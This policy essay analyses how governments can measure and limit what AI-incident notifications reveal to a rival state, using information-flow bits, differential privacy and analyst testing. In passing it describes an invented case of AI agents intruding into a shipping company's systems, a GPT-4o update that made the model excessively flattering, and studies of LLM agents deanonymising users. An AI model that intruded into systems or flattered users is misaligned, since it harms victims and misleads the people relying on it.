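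Paul Triolo told VOA that a channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. The Iraqi case supports him, since Saddam had reason to treat the inspectors as a threat once the CIA had used their visits for other purposes. Washington and Beijing would each find it hard to tell whether the other had misused a notification. If hackers attacked a laboratory soon after its government had reported a weakness there, officials would probably blame the report, even if the hackers had found the weakness themselves.

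## Estimating the leakage before a report is sent

To decide whether a warning is worth the leakage, a sender first has to estimate what it would reveal. Officials can get a rough estimate by checking the draft against a list of secrets. They can also calculate how much the draft would improve a rival's guesses about them, or give it to analysts who don't know the secrets and see what they work out.

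### Reviewing the draft

The review has four steps:

1. List the secrets that matter, each as a question with a definite answer. "How long do intrusions by our companies' agents usually go unnoticed?" is a usable entry. "Our AI capabilities" is not, because almost every sentence in a report bears on it.
2. Estimate what the rival already believes about each question, in probabilities where possible.
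3. Go through the draft field by field, noting which questions each field bears on and how far it would move the rival's answer.
4. Read the fields together, then alongside earlier reports and everything that the company and the victim have published.

The sender should finish the first two steps before any incident happens, because a day's delay can make a warning useless. It will probably need both the company, which knows what its models can do and how it monitors them, and the intelligence services, which have the best idea of what the rival knows.

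Suppose that on 20 March a government drafts a notification about an intrusion at a shipping company in a rival country. The company has good logs. According to the draft, about 400 agents running an internal version of a commercial model broke in on 3 March. The developer found them nine days later and has since withdrawn a login that several teams shared.

| Detail in the draft | Question it bears on | What the rival probably has | What the detail adds |
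|---|---|---|---|
| Internal version of the model | Do companies run models they don't sell? | A strong suspicion | Confirmation for one company |
| About 400 agents | How much do companies run their models? | Logs of several hundred connections | Little |
| Found after nine days | How long do intrusions go unnoticed? | The start date | The answer in this case |
| Shared login withdrawn | Which weaknesses might recur? | Nothing | A weakness to look for at other companies |

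A reviewer would question the last two details first, because the shipping company needs neither of them to protect itself.

The rival can learn more by combining the fields. The developer found the agents on 12 March, so the rival can calculate that the warning took another eight days. If the draft also gave the agents' total running time as 9,600 agent-hours, the rival could divide by 400 and learn that each agent ran for about a day on average. If an earlier notification gave a detection lag of 30 days, the nine-day lag in this one would suggest that monitoring had improved.

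Privacy regulators have the same problem with personal data. Guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, calls it the mosaic or jigsaw effect. In its example, a table of COVID-19 patients includes only one person in their twenties, whom a reader might identify with the help of news reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts' views about reporting attacks on AI agents, warns that a rare combination of incident categories can likewise identify a case. For example, only one company might match the sector, month and type of attack in a report, even if many match each category separately.

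They also warn that someone might attack an organisation purely to make it file a report, and then read the report for confidential information. A sender should therefore ask whether the rival could have caused the incident. If it did, it already knows how the intrusion happened and would learn most from the parts of the report that describe the defenders' reaction.

### Measuring leakage in bits

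Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer science that measures how much a system's observable behavior reveals about a secret. An incident report can be treated as the output of such a system. Smith (2009) argued in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that a measure of leaked information should help bound the resulting threat, and focused on the threat that someone guesses the secret in one try.

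A secret's vulnerability is the chance that the rival's best single guess is right. Leakage is the growth in that chance, on a logarithmic scale:

leakage in bits = log₂ (vulnerability after the report ÷ vulnerability before)

One bit means that the chance has doubled.

In an invented example, the sender's best model is at one of four capability levels. The rival assigns these levels probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, from lowest to highest. The rival's best guess is level 3, so the vulnerability is 0.4. If the report names the level, the rival becomes certain, and the leakage is log₂(1 ÷ 0.4) = 1.32 bits.

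Now suppose that the report places the model only in the lower or the upper pair of levels:

- There is a 0.3 chance that it names the lower pair. The rival then guesses level 2 and is right with probability 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 67%.
- There is a 0.7 chance that it names the upper pair. The rival then guesses level 3 and is right with probability 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 57%.

The average chance of guessing correctly is 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.6, so the leakage is log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.58 bits. The vaguer wording leaks less than half as much.

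Because the formula uses a ratio, its result doesn't show the starting point. A rise from 0.4% to 1% is also 1.32 bits, though the rival would still almost certainly guess wrong. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) defines leakage both as a ratio and as a difference, and officials would benefit from looking at both.

Before Smith, researchers mostly measured leakage with Shannon entropy, roughly the average uncertainty in bits. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) repeats a comparison of two programs that shows the problem with this measure. The first reveals a whole 64-bit secret an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise, while the second always reveals the secret's last nine bits. By the Shannon measure, the second leaks more, 9 bits against about 8.2. But an attacker has better than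 a one-in-eight chance of guessing the whole secret after the first program runs, and only a one-in-2⁵⁵ chance (about one in 36 million billion) after the second. A government that writes seven careful reports and one careless one resembles the first program.

### When some secrets count for more

A rival may not need an exact answer, or may care about one possibility far more than the rest. Mário Alvim, Smith and others extended the measure to such cases with a gain function, which gives the rival a score between 0 and 1 for each combination of guess and truth. Vulnerability is then the highest average score the rival can achieve.

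The table applies two sets of weights to the same four levels. In the first, a guess that is one level off earns half a point. In the second, correctly identifying level 4 earns a full point and correctly identifying any other level earns 0.2. The second set might suit a rival that worries only about the most dangerous models.

| What the report states | Leakage, exact guesses only | Leakage, near misses earn half | Leakage, level 4 matters most |
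|---|---|---|---|
| The exact level | 1.32 bits | 0.62 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Lower or upper pair | 0.58 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Whether it is level 4 | 0.81 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.34 bits |

If near misses count, the rival can already expect a score of 0.65 by guessing level 3, so the report adds less. The weights also affect which vague wording leaks less. Stating only whether the model is at level 4 leaks more than naming the pair if the rival wants an exact answer or cares mainly about level 4. The two wordings leak the same amount if near misses are nearly as useful to the rival as exact answers.

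A sender that knows neither the rival's beliefs nor its priorities can still calculate an upper limit on leakage. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) explains that a program can leak at most the logarithm of the number of different outputs it can produce. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites the "miracle" theorem, which extends this kind of limit to any gain function. A report that names one of four levels can therefore leak at most 2 bits about anything, or 1 bit if it names only one of two pairs of levels.

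Counting the different reports a form allows gives an upper limit on its leakage, which is useful when designing the form. Five multiple-choice fields with four options each allow 1,024 different reports, so the form can leak at most 10 bits. The real leakage will usually be much lower. The limit doesn't include what the time of submission can reveal, and a free-text box allows so many different reports that the limit becomes too high to be useful.

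### Judging one actual draft

The 0.58 bits in the example is an average over the reports the sender might send, which suits a government choosing a form in advance. After an incident, there is one draft and one set of facts. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) shows that the usual calculation can mislead in that case.

In a case adapted from theirs, a rival is 87.5% sure that a laboratory has no unreleased model and splits the remaining probability equally between one and several. The draft reveals that the laboratory has at least one. The rival now considers one and several equally likely, so its apparent chance of guessing right has fallen from 87.5% to 50%. The formula therefore gives a leakage of about −0.8 bits, even though the rival has learned that a firm belief was wrong.

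Soares and colleagues fix this by scoring the rival's old and new guesses against the best available account of the truth. Here the sender knows the truth, so it can see that the old guess was certain to be wrong and the new one has an even chance of being right. A sender should therefore check a draft most carefully where it thinks the rival is mistaken, because the rival can learn the most from a single sentence there.

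### Adding up many reports

A government that approves each notification separately may never notice how much it has revealed in total. Statistical agencies face the same problem when they publish thousands of tables from one census. *Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis for the Federal Statistical Agencies* (2017) describes each release as an "almost harmless little cut", but together the releases can completely expose some people's data.

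Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives agencies a way to track how much their publications could reveal. A publication method has a privacy parameter of ε (epsilon) if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, no published result is more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other, where e is about 2.718. When ε is small, readers can learn very little from the results about whether any one person is in the data or what their record contains.

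Under the composition rule, the parameters add up, so ten publications with ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1. This follows from Bayes' rule, since e^ε is the largest possible likelihood ratio for each publication, and multiplying the ratios adds their exponents.

The table shows how far a rival that starts with a 20% belief in some secret could move if each report had ε = 0.1 and every report pushed the same way (invented figures):

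| Reports | Combined ε | Highest possible ratio | Highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 20 | 2 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 40 | 4 | 54.6 | 93% |

The guarantee holds only because the agency adds randomness to what it publishes, and an ordinary notification has none. If a sender names an unreleased model, the rival can be practically sure that the model exists, so no finite ε bounds the leakage.

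A sender can still keep the same kind of running total. For each secret, it can estimate the likelihood ratio of every report and add up the logarithms. If three reports have ratios of 1.5, 2 and 1.3, the natural logarithms are 0.41, 0.69 and 0.26, which add up to 1.36, a combined ratio of about 3.9. For each estimate, the sender has to assume that the rival has read the earlier reports, so repeating a fact adds nothing to the total.

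An agency can also set a budget for the total leakage across its reports. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* explains that agencies can design such systems when they know the permitted queries in advance, but nobody can list next year's AI incidents. A government would have to reserve part of its budget for unexpected incidents, and officials should be able to exceed the budget to send a serious warning.

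### Testing the draft on analysts

All these calculations rely on someone's judgement of how a reader would react. A sender with enough time can test that judgement:

1. It recruits analysts who know the field but not the secrets, and gives them all a file of what the rival probably knows.
2. It gives half of them, chosen at random, the draft as well.
3. Every analyst answers the questions on the list of secrets, gives a probability for each possible answer and cites the evidence.
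4. The sender compares the probabilities that the two groups gave to the true answers.

If the analysts without the draft typically give the true capability level a 30% probability, and those with it give 60%, the draft leaks about one bit about that level.

The group without the draft is necessary because people guess many things correctly with no evidence. In the preprint *Reading Is Not Leaking*, independent researcher Al Ameen (2026) measured this effect. He invented sixteen companies with complete private records, generated a public record for each, and scored AI models and his own software on 128 questions about the companies' secrets, such as whether a company was about to be acquired. Giving the most common answer to every question, without reading anything, was right in 479 of 1,842 cases. A sender that counted only right answers would therefore attribute many correct guesses to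 the draft.

Al Ameen also ran a version of the before-and-after test. He added 64 articles and interviews that stated 363 of the secrets in ordinary prose, and asked four language models the same questions again:

| Model | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55 | 254 |
| Gemma 4 | 148 | 351 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 185 | 440 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 212 | 445 |

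The models scored very differently before they were given the articles, partly because some guessed more than others, but they gained similar amounts from them, between 199 and 255 answers. The gain is the better measure of what the new text revealed. A careful notification would not state secrets as plainly, so its effect should be smaller and harder to detect.

Before publishing tables from the 2011 census, Britain's Office for National Statistics tested whether people could be identified from them. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) explains that the office recruited its own staff and contractors as intruders because outsiders could not see unpublished census data. The intruders used public information to try to identify themselves, people they knew or strangers, and stated how confident they were in each claim.

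The office had swapped some households between areas, so a person who seemed unique in a table might really live somewhere else. It therefore judged the tables by the share of claims that were correct and did not count a single correct claim as a failure. The same standard suits a notification, because a rival that can't tell its right guesses from its wrong ones has learned little. A government would have the same trouble recruiting, since many of the people it trusts with a draft already know the answers.

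Tests can also show that a detail is safe to disclose. In 2005 Britain's Department of Health refused to release detailed abortion statistics, fearing that small numbers could reveal information about patients. The High Court ruled in 2011 that the department's disclosure controls were overly cautious in some circumstances. According to Tudor and colleagues, a key reason was that the department had no practical evidence that anyone could identify the patients. If a company claims that every detail of an incident is too sensitive to share, a government could ask it for practical evidence of the risk.

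### Using AI tools in the test

AI agents make such tests much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify the user. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), and 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

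These users were probably easier to find than most because they had not tried to hide. In a more realistic test, the agent looked at partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists and apparently identified nine, with two wrong guesses. The researchers checked these matches by hand and can't be sure of the true rate. A sender that leaves a victim's name out of a notification should run the same test on its own draft.

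Deleting sensitive words is not enough either. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested redaction in *RedacBench* using 514 real texts, mostly emails from Enron, the failed American energy company, and from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state. They listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the texts, marked the ones that various security policies protected, and asked AI models to redact the texts. Another model then judged which facts a reader could still infer. When the models only masked sensitive words and phrases, between 48% and 64% of the protected facts could still be inferred. The most thorough rewriting removed 80.9% of the protected facts, but it kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones.

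AI readers also miss things. In another experiment, Al Ameen planted 235 plainly stated facts in the public records, and the four language models recovered between 51% and 73% of them. His automatic marking could not settle another 46 to 64 answers per model, so the true recovery rates may be higher. A sender could add a few harmless facts to the test version of a draft and count how many its readers find. If they miss half of those, their failure to find a real secret is only weak evidence that it is well hidden.

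The evidence that AI models cite needs checking by hand. Al Ameen looked at correct answers that a model supported with an accurate quotation from the original records. The quotation established the answer in 65% of cases for Gemini but only 3% for Llama. In the other cases, the answers were closer to lucky guesses, and removing the quoted sentences would not have made the secrets safer.

Al Ameen designed his software to run on an ordinary laptop because sending sensitive material to an outside company's model discloses it. For the same reason, a government would need to run the test on its own secure machines, perhaps with weaker models than the rival's.

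### Limits of the estimates

The largest uncertainty is what the rival already believes. If it was already 90% sure of the right level in the earlier example, naming the level would leak only 0.15 bits, but if it thought all four equally likely, naming it would leak 2 bits. The rival's beliefs may also be wrong. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone propose a measure of leakage that allows for inaccurate, misleading or outdated information, though the sender still has to guess what information the rival has.

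A rival's secret sources are even harder to allow for. A rival with a stolen staff list or an intercepted message may understand a phrase that means nothing to the test analysts. The sender can give some of the analysts documents that it fears the rival has, but it can't include material stolen without its knowledge. The British anonymisation guidance suggests testing against a "motivated intruder" and setting aside purely hypothetical risks. That is a reasonable standard for protecting the public's data, but an intelligence service has far more time, money and hidden information than that intruder.

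Small numbers of analysts are another problem. Suppose four of ten analysts name the right level without the draft, and seven of ten do with it. Even if the draft made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If none of ten analysts finds a secret, the chance that a similar analyst would find it could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. AI tools allow hundreds of attempts, but repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they give less information than the same number of independent readers.

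Serious AI incidents are too rare for a state to check its leakage estimates against experience, and the state seldom learns what a rival concluded from a report. Al Ameen mentions a military case where such a check was possible. An audit found that routine flight filings had let an enemy anticipate a third of bombing missions, and changes to the filings cut that share to one in twenty. Bombing missions were frequent and the enemy's reactions were visible, but AI notifications will probably be infrequent and rivals' reactions to them hard to see.

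Officials could also trust a low estimate too much. When Al Ameen added one more reader to his pool, the number of questions that nobody had ever answered correctly fell from 61 to 56, even though the companies' records had not changed. A secret that the sender forgot to put on its list will also appear to leak nothing. Even when the estimate is correct, a reader with a low chance of guessing right will sometimes do so.

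An estimate also goes out of date, because a rival can combine an old report with information that becomes public later. For this reason, the British guidance recommends reviewing risk assessments regularly. If a review finds that an old notification now reveals a shared login or an unreleased model, the sender can still change the login and stop withholding the model's existence from later warnings.

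## Limiting the leakage while keeping the report useful

Once officials know roughly what a draft would reveal, they can start cutting it. It is better to first work out what the rival receiving the report has to do, keep the facts those tasks require, and then remove the rest or make it less specific. If officials work only from the list of secrets, they may cut so much that the rival can't act on the warning.

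### What the recipient has to do

A government that receives a warning about an AI incident has five urgent tasks:

- recognise the event, by matching the warning to something in its own records;
- judge whether anyone intended it;
- find out whether it is still under way;
- protect its own systems;
- reach someone who can answer questions.

None of these requires a full explanation of what went wrong. In one scenario published in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, an American autonomous system malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Chinese forces watching it would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered the manoeuvre, but not which component had failed.

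*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten documented incidents. Most of the criteria concern effects, such as how severe the harm is, whether other countries must help to contain it and whether anyone can undo the damage. The only two that depend much on why the system failed are whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones and whether a near miss has exposed a fault that other systems may have.

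Whether a report reaches someone who can understand it depends more on staffing than on the text. Elmgren and Koh write that the existing lines between Washington and Beijing lack specialists who could describe an AI incident or judge how serious it is. They suggest that the State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with AI developers, and that the Chinese foreign ministry could run the other end with the country's internet regulator. Triolo also expects both sides to need dedicated technical staff, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. With a competent contact at each end, the first message can be shorter, because the recipient can ask for anything else it needs. The sender will also learn from those questions what the recipient could not see for itself.

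### The nuclear precedent

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify, directly or through the IAEA, any country that an accident may physically affect, and then promptly supply specified data. The table lists the data that Article 5 requires, with suggested counterparts for an AI incident.

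| Data in the Convention | Counterpart for an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Time, nature and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident | When the incident began and which of the recipient's systems it has reached |
| Facility or activity involved | The type of activity, such as a test or a product in ordinary use |
| Cause and likely development, as far as they bear on a release across borders | Whether the activity is spreading, with the cause only if it affects the spread |
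| General characteristics of the release, including its quantity, composition and height | What the agents do inside a victim's systems and the traces they leave |
| Weather and water conditions that affect the spread | Suppliers and networks that both countries use |
| Results of environmental monitoring | What other victims have seen |
| Protective measures outside the site, in place or planned | Steps to stop the activity, and advice to victims |
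| Predicted behaviour of the release over time | When the activity should end, and whether it could resume |

Most of the list describes the cloud of fallout. The little it includes about the reactor doesn't cover its design, its operators' training or the safety rules they broke. The Convention's test is whether information is "relevant to minimizing the radiological consequences" in the affected states. It also requires governments to name contacts available at any hour and to answer follow-up questions as far as reasonably practicable.

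Elmgren and Koh limit their proposed channel by subject instead. It would carry technical information about events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, and would exclude gradual problems such as a decline in a model's performance. That definition limits the number of notifications but does little to protect the sender once a notification is due. The Convention's test protects the sender more, because an official can apply it to each sentence and cut whatever the recipient doesn't need to limit the damage in its own country.

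The nuclear case was easier in two ways. Sweden could measure the fallout with its own instruments, while the victim of an AI intrusion may not know that it has happened. The Convention also makes reporting accidents with nuclear weapons optional, so governments could accept the duty to report other accidents without exposing their arsenals. Commercial and government AI can't be separated as cleanly, because a company's commercial model may be close to what its government would use for espionage.

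### Coarser facts

Coarsening changes "nine days" to "under a month" and "400 agents" to "hundreds". This prevents a rival from getting exact estimates, either from one field or by combining several. A rival who reads that "hundreds" of agents used "thousands" of agent-hours can conclude only that the average run lasted between one and 100 hours.

The same vagueness makes it harder for a recipient to find the event in its records. A company told only that something happened "in March" may have to search a month of logs. A sender should therefore keep facts about itself vague, such as when it noticed the incident, but be exact about what happened on the recipient's systems, which the recipient could in principle see anyway.

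The two governments should agree on the ranges before any incident. An official who chooses a range afterwards will be tempted to write a narrow one, such as "eight to ten days", which reveals almost as much as the exact figure.

Pustozerova and colleagues argue for replacing narrative with categories that are each broad enough to contain a fair number of reports, so that readers can't work out which organisation filed a report. They acknowledge that the categories must still be fine enough to separate incidents that differ in important ways. Their reason for using broad categories doesn't apply to notifications, because the rival already knows which government sent the message. However, a broad category can still hide the exact value of a fact from the rival.

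Reasonable people may also classify the same incident differently, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The paper leaves open whether a complete set of categories can avoid becoming "too coarse to be informative". If the sender files an intrusion under "malfunction" and the victim's government files it under "unauthorised access", the mismatch could look like a cover-up. Agreeing on worked examples in advance would help.

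### Observable signs instead of causes

A sender can describe the outward signs of an incident and leave out why it happened. The signs might include the network addresses the agents connected from, the accounts they created and when they were active. This blocks most inferences about security weaknesses and many about capability. If the victim has good logs, the signs themselves leak almost nothing. The US securities rule takes a similar approach.

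Signs help more with cleaning up after an incident than with preventing the next one, because another group of agents would probably use different addresses and accounts. They also don't help a recipient judge whether several small incidents belong together. In tests by Gomez and colleagues, a wave of sexual deepfakes reached the threshold for international action only after the researchers grouped the images by shared cause and assessed them as one incident.

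### Delay

A sender that withholds the technical cause of an incident until a fix exists stops the rival from exploiting the flaw in the meantime. But if the recipient has the same flaw, it stays exposed for just as long. The delay can also make the sender look slow to notice the incident, even if it spent most of that time on repairs.

Sending the message in two parts avoids much of this. The sender can pass on the signs, the statement of intent and the contact immediately, and add the cause once the supplier has released a patch. The sender should not withhold the cause until everyone has installed the patch, since many organisations take months. An unfinished investigation is not a good reason to delay the first message either. OpenAI waited for its own investigation before telling Australia about the Medicare breach, and the portal stayed online with the weakness in it.

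### A fixed form and timetable

When officials write each notification from scratch, the rival can study their wording and what they chose to mention. A fixed form removes most of those choices. After the September agreement, *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended a standard text template. The template could start from the OECD's list of 29 criteria, which international standards bodies are turning into a formal standard, according to NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870*. But a warning needs far fewer than 29 fields, and a form designed for learning across an industry would have fields for much that a sender should withhold from a rival.

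Forms handle new kinds of event badly. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Such a taxonomy would now put most incidents under "other". A free-text box solves that problem but brings back the revealing choices.

If updates arrive on a fixed timetable, whether or not there is news, the rival cannot tell from their timing when a discovery was made. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the EU Code requires updates every four weeks after the first report until the incident is over, and a final report within 60 days after that.

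The first message is harder to schedule, because a short deadline reveals the date of detection. A government could instead send minor notifications every Monday, so that the rival would learn only the week of detection. The delay would average about three and a half days, which is tolerable for an incident that has ended but not for one in progress.

Some reporting triggers should leave governments no discretion. Gomez and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox. If two governments agreed to report every theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a notification would reveal that a theft had happened but not how worried the sender was.

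### Routine messages

Elmgren and Koh want the channel kept "warm" through regular exchanges outside emergencies. They build on a distinction made by the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers. The Forum describes information sharing as continuous and often informal, and incident reporting as formal notice of a particular event.

If the channel between two governments carries only emergency messages, anyone who notices a message passing knows that an emergency is under way, even if they can't read it. If the governments also exchange a routine message every week, and send two emergency messages a year (invented figures), the chance that any one message concerns an emergency is 2 in 54, or about 4%. The routine messages hide emergencies from third countries and journalists more than from the rival government, which can read the text. But they also let an official ask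 the rival "is this yours?" without the question itself causing alarm.

Regular messages also show whether the line works. For decades, operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour. Beijing never formally suspended its defence phone line with Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. But according to Elmgren and Koh, it cancelled so many related talks that the line was effectively unusable. A missed weekly message would have given Washington an early sign of that.

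Officials who receive many routine messages may read an urgent one carelessly, so urgent messages need an unmistakable label. Routine messages should also avoid a standing line such as "no incidents this month", because it would force the sender either to disclose every incident or to lie. A rival that discovered the lie would doubt later warnings.

### Noisy totals

Governments may also want to exchange yearly totals, to show trends without discussing cases. They could add random noise to each total, as statistical agencies do under differential privacy. With the standard method, which draws the noise from a bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution, the chance that a published total is wrong by more than some amount t is:

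chance = e^(−ε × t)

With ε = 0.5, the reported figure for a true total of 6 would be off by more than 3 about 22% of the time, making it nearly useless for judging a trend. For a true total of 600, the reported figure would almost never be off by more than 12, or 2%.

The noise hides whether any particular incident is in the total, so a rival that knows of one can't confirm that the sender counted it. But the total still shows roughly how many incidents the sender counted. If the sender wanted to conceal how much it runs its models, it would need noise about as large as the total, which would make the figure pointless to publish. Noisy totals therefore suit a government that worries about revealing one embarrassing case rather than its scale of use.

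Simply suppressing small numbers gives weaker protection. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone who knows the release rules could file reports designed to expose other people's reports. If a government published a category only when it contained at least five incidents, a rival that had secretly caused four could conclude from the category's appearance that there had been at least one more.

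### One notification in three versions

The shipping company from the earlier invented example can show how the measures combine. The sender's full draft, dated 20 March, reads:

> On 3 March about 400 agents running an internal version of a commercial model entered the shipping company's systems. The developer discovered them on 12 March and stopped them the next day. The cause was a login shared by several teams, which the developer has withdrawn. Neither the developer nor our government intended this. We attach the network addresses the agents used and the accounts they created. Our duty officer will answer questions at any hour.

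The coarsened version uses broader categories but keeps the attachment:

> On 3 March several hundred AI agents belonging to a company in our country entered the systems of the shipping company. The developer has stopped them. The cause was a weakness in access control. Neither the developer nor our government intended this. We attach the network addresses the agents used and the accounts they created. Our duty officer will answer questions at any hour.

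The minimal version has almost no detail:

> AI agents belonging to a company in our country recently entered the systems of a company in yours. The activity has stopped and nobody intended it. Our duty officer will answer questions at any hour.

To score the leakage, the sender estimates the probability the rival assigns to the true answer to each question before and after reading the report. Each doubling of that probability counts as one bit. All the probabilities are invented, and the rival is assumed to have the company's logs.

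| Question about the sender | Belief before | After full version | After coarsened | After minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer run a model it does not sell? | 80% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Were hundreds of agents involved? | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Did the developer take one to three weeks to notice? | 25% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Was the weakness a shared login? | 10% | 100% | 25% | 10% |
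| **Total leakage** | | **5.8 bits** | **2.5 bits** | **1.0 bit** |

Even the minimal version leaks some information through its date. The rival began with four equally likely ranges for the detection lag: under a week, one to three weeks, three weeks to two months, and longer. According to the logs, the intrusion began on 3 March and the warning came 17 days later, which rules out the two longest ranges.

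| Recipient's task | Full | Coarsened | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the event | Yes | Yes | Only if the company has already noticed something |
| Judge intent | Yes, with evidence to check | Yes, with evidence to check | Only on the sender's word |
| Know whether it is under way | Yes | Yes | Only on the sender's word |
| Protect its systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reach someone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

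The coarsened version supports every task and leaks less than half as much as the full one. No task depends on the number of agents or on the words "a weakness in access control". Removing them lowers the leakage to 1.0 bit, the same as for the minimal version, and the recipient can still do every task. The attachment leaks almost nothing, since the addresses and accounts are already in the company's logs. If the logs were poor, the rival might learn something new from the attachment, such as which hosting service the developer uses.

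The totals are rough. Adding the bits assumes that the four questions are unrelated and weights every bit equally, though the sender may care far more about the shared login than about the size of the group. The score also leaves out the identity of the sender's country, which it treats as the purpose of the warning.

### What investigators need

Investigators would struggle to find out why the agents broke in from the trimmed notification alone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for finding causes, modelled on accident investigations in aviation and other dangerous industries. Causes may lie in the system (its training and built-in instructions), the context (the task, tools and information the agent had) or the agent's own errors of understanding or decision. To test these possible causes, investigators need three kinds of evidence,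 each of which would also be valuable to a rival.

| Evidence | What investigators can establish | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, including the agent's written reasoning | Where the agent went wrong and whether it misunderstood its task | Model capability and the size of its computing budget |
| System documentation and access to the system | Whether training or instructions made the failure likely | Training methods and unreleased models |
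| Information about tools | Whether the agent had faulty tools or more access than it needed | Suppliers and security weaknesses |

Broad categories can't replace this evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and the company later suspected that the combination had caused the problem. A report that only classified the incident as "training" would have been accurate but would not have helped anyone avoid a repeat. Ezell and colleagues add that public incident databases rarely contain sensitive evidence such as an agent's reasoning, because contributors submit reports voluntarily.

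Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of an agent's messages, reasoning and use of memory, the freedom it was supposed to have and actually had, and who or what gave it each task. They also want standard reports without narrative. They reconcile these demands by separating the evidence an organisation keeps from what it discloses, and by varying the detail according to whether the report is for the public, for people trying to reproduce the incident or for a court. Ezell and colleagues similarly distinguish what belongs in a report from what developers should keep for investigators who ask.

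Between two rival states, the developer would preserve all the evidence, its own government would see what it needs, and the rival would receive the short warning. This arrangement works only if the evidence survives. Pustozerova and colleagues note that some of the text an agent works from may exist only while the agent is running, and that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could expire before anyone notices a slow attack. Once a company has an incident to report, the EU Code requires it to keep the documentation for at least five years.

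Limiting leakage can still make reports less useful. If agents from two countries keep failing for the same reason, neither government can see the pattern while both withhold causes. A government can sometimes pass on the lesson without disclosing the incident. Months later, in a routine exchange about good practice, it could recommend that laboratories stop letting teams share logins, without naming a company or date. The rival's laboratories could then fix the same weakness, and their agents would be less likely to break into the sender's hospitals. But the lesson would arrive too late to help with an incident in progress, and a rival that had received several earlier notifications might still guess which incident prompted it.

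Trimming reports can also help a government learn more from its own companies. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about intellectual property led to under-reporting, and to European aviation, where the law requires reports but also requires officials to remove identifying details and avoid blaming those who report. A developer would have less reason to hide an incident if it trusted its government to remove identifying details from the notification.

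Governments could also agree on access levels for sensitive evidence, so that a few named experts see more than the ministries do, or write a releasable summary alongside a secret report. A neutral go-between could hold the details and confirm particular facts to either side, though no international body currently does this for AI.

### Blanks, disbelief and other people's reports

The most obvious objection to trimming is that analysts learn from what is missing. Suppose a sender always leaves a form's box for the model's name empty when the model is unreleased. If the sender fills it in for nine out of ten released models, an empty box is ten times as likely with an unreleased model as with a released one. Leaving it empty for half of the released models cuts that ratio to 2. If the sender always leaves it empty, the ratio is 1, so analysts learn nothing from the empty box and the form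 could omit it.

A short form that both governments always complete is therefore safer than a long one that they fill in when it suits them. The first notification matters most because it sets the level of detail the rival will expect. If a sender starts with precise times and counts and then writes "several", it will draw attention to the incident it most wants to play down. Adding detail later is safer than withdrawing it, provided the sender is willing to keep giving that detail.

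Coarse reports are also harder to believe. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the planned US–China channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step, with no enforcement or verification, to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The recipient will therefore have to judge each message by its contents.

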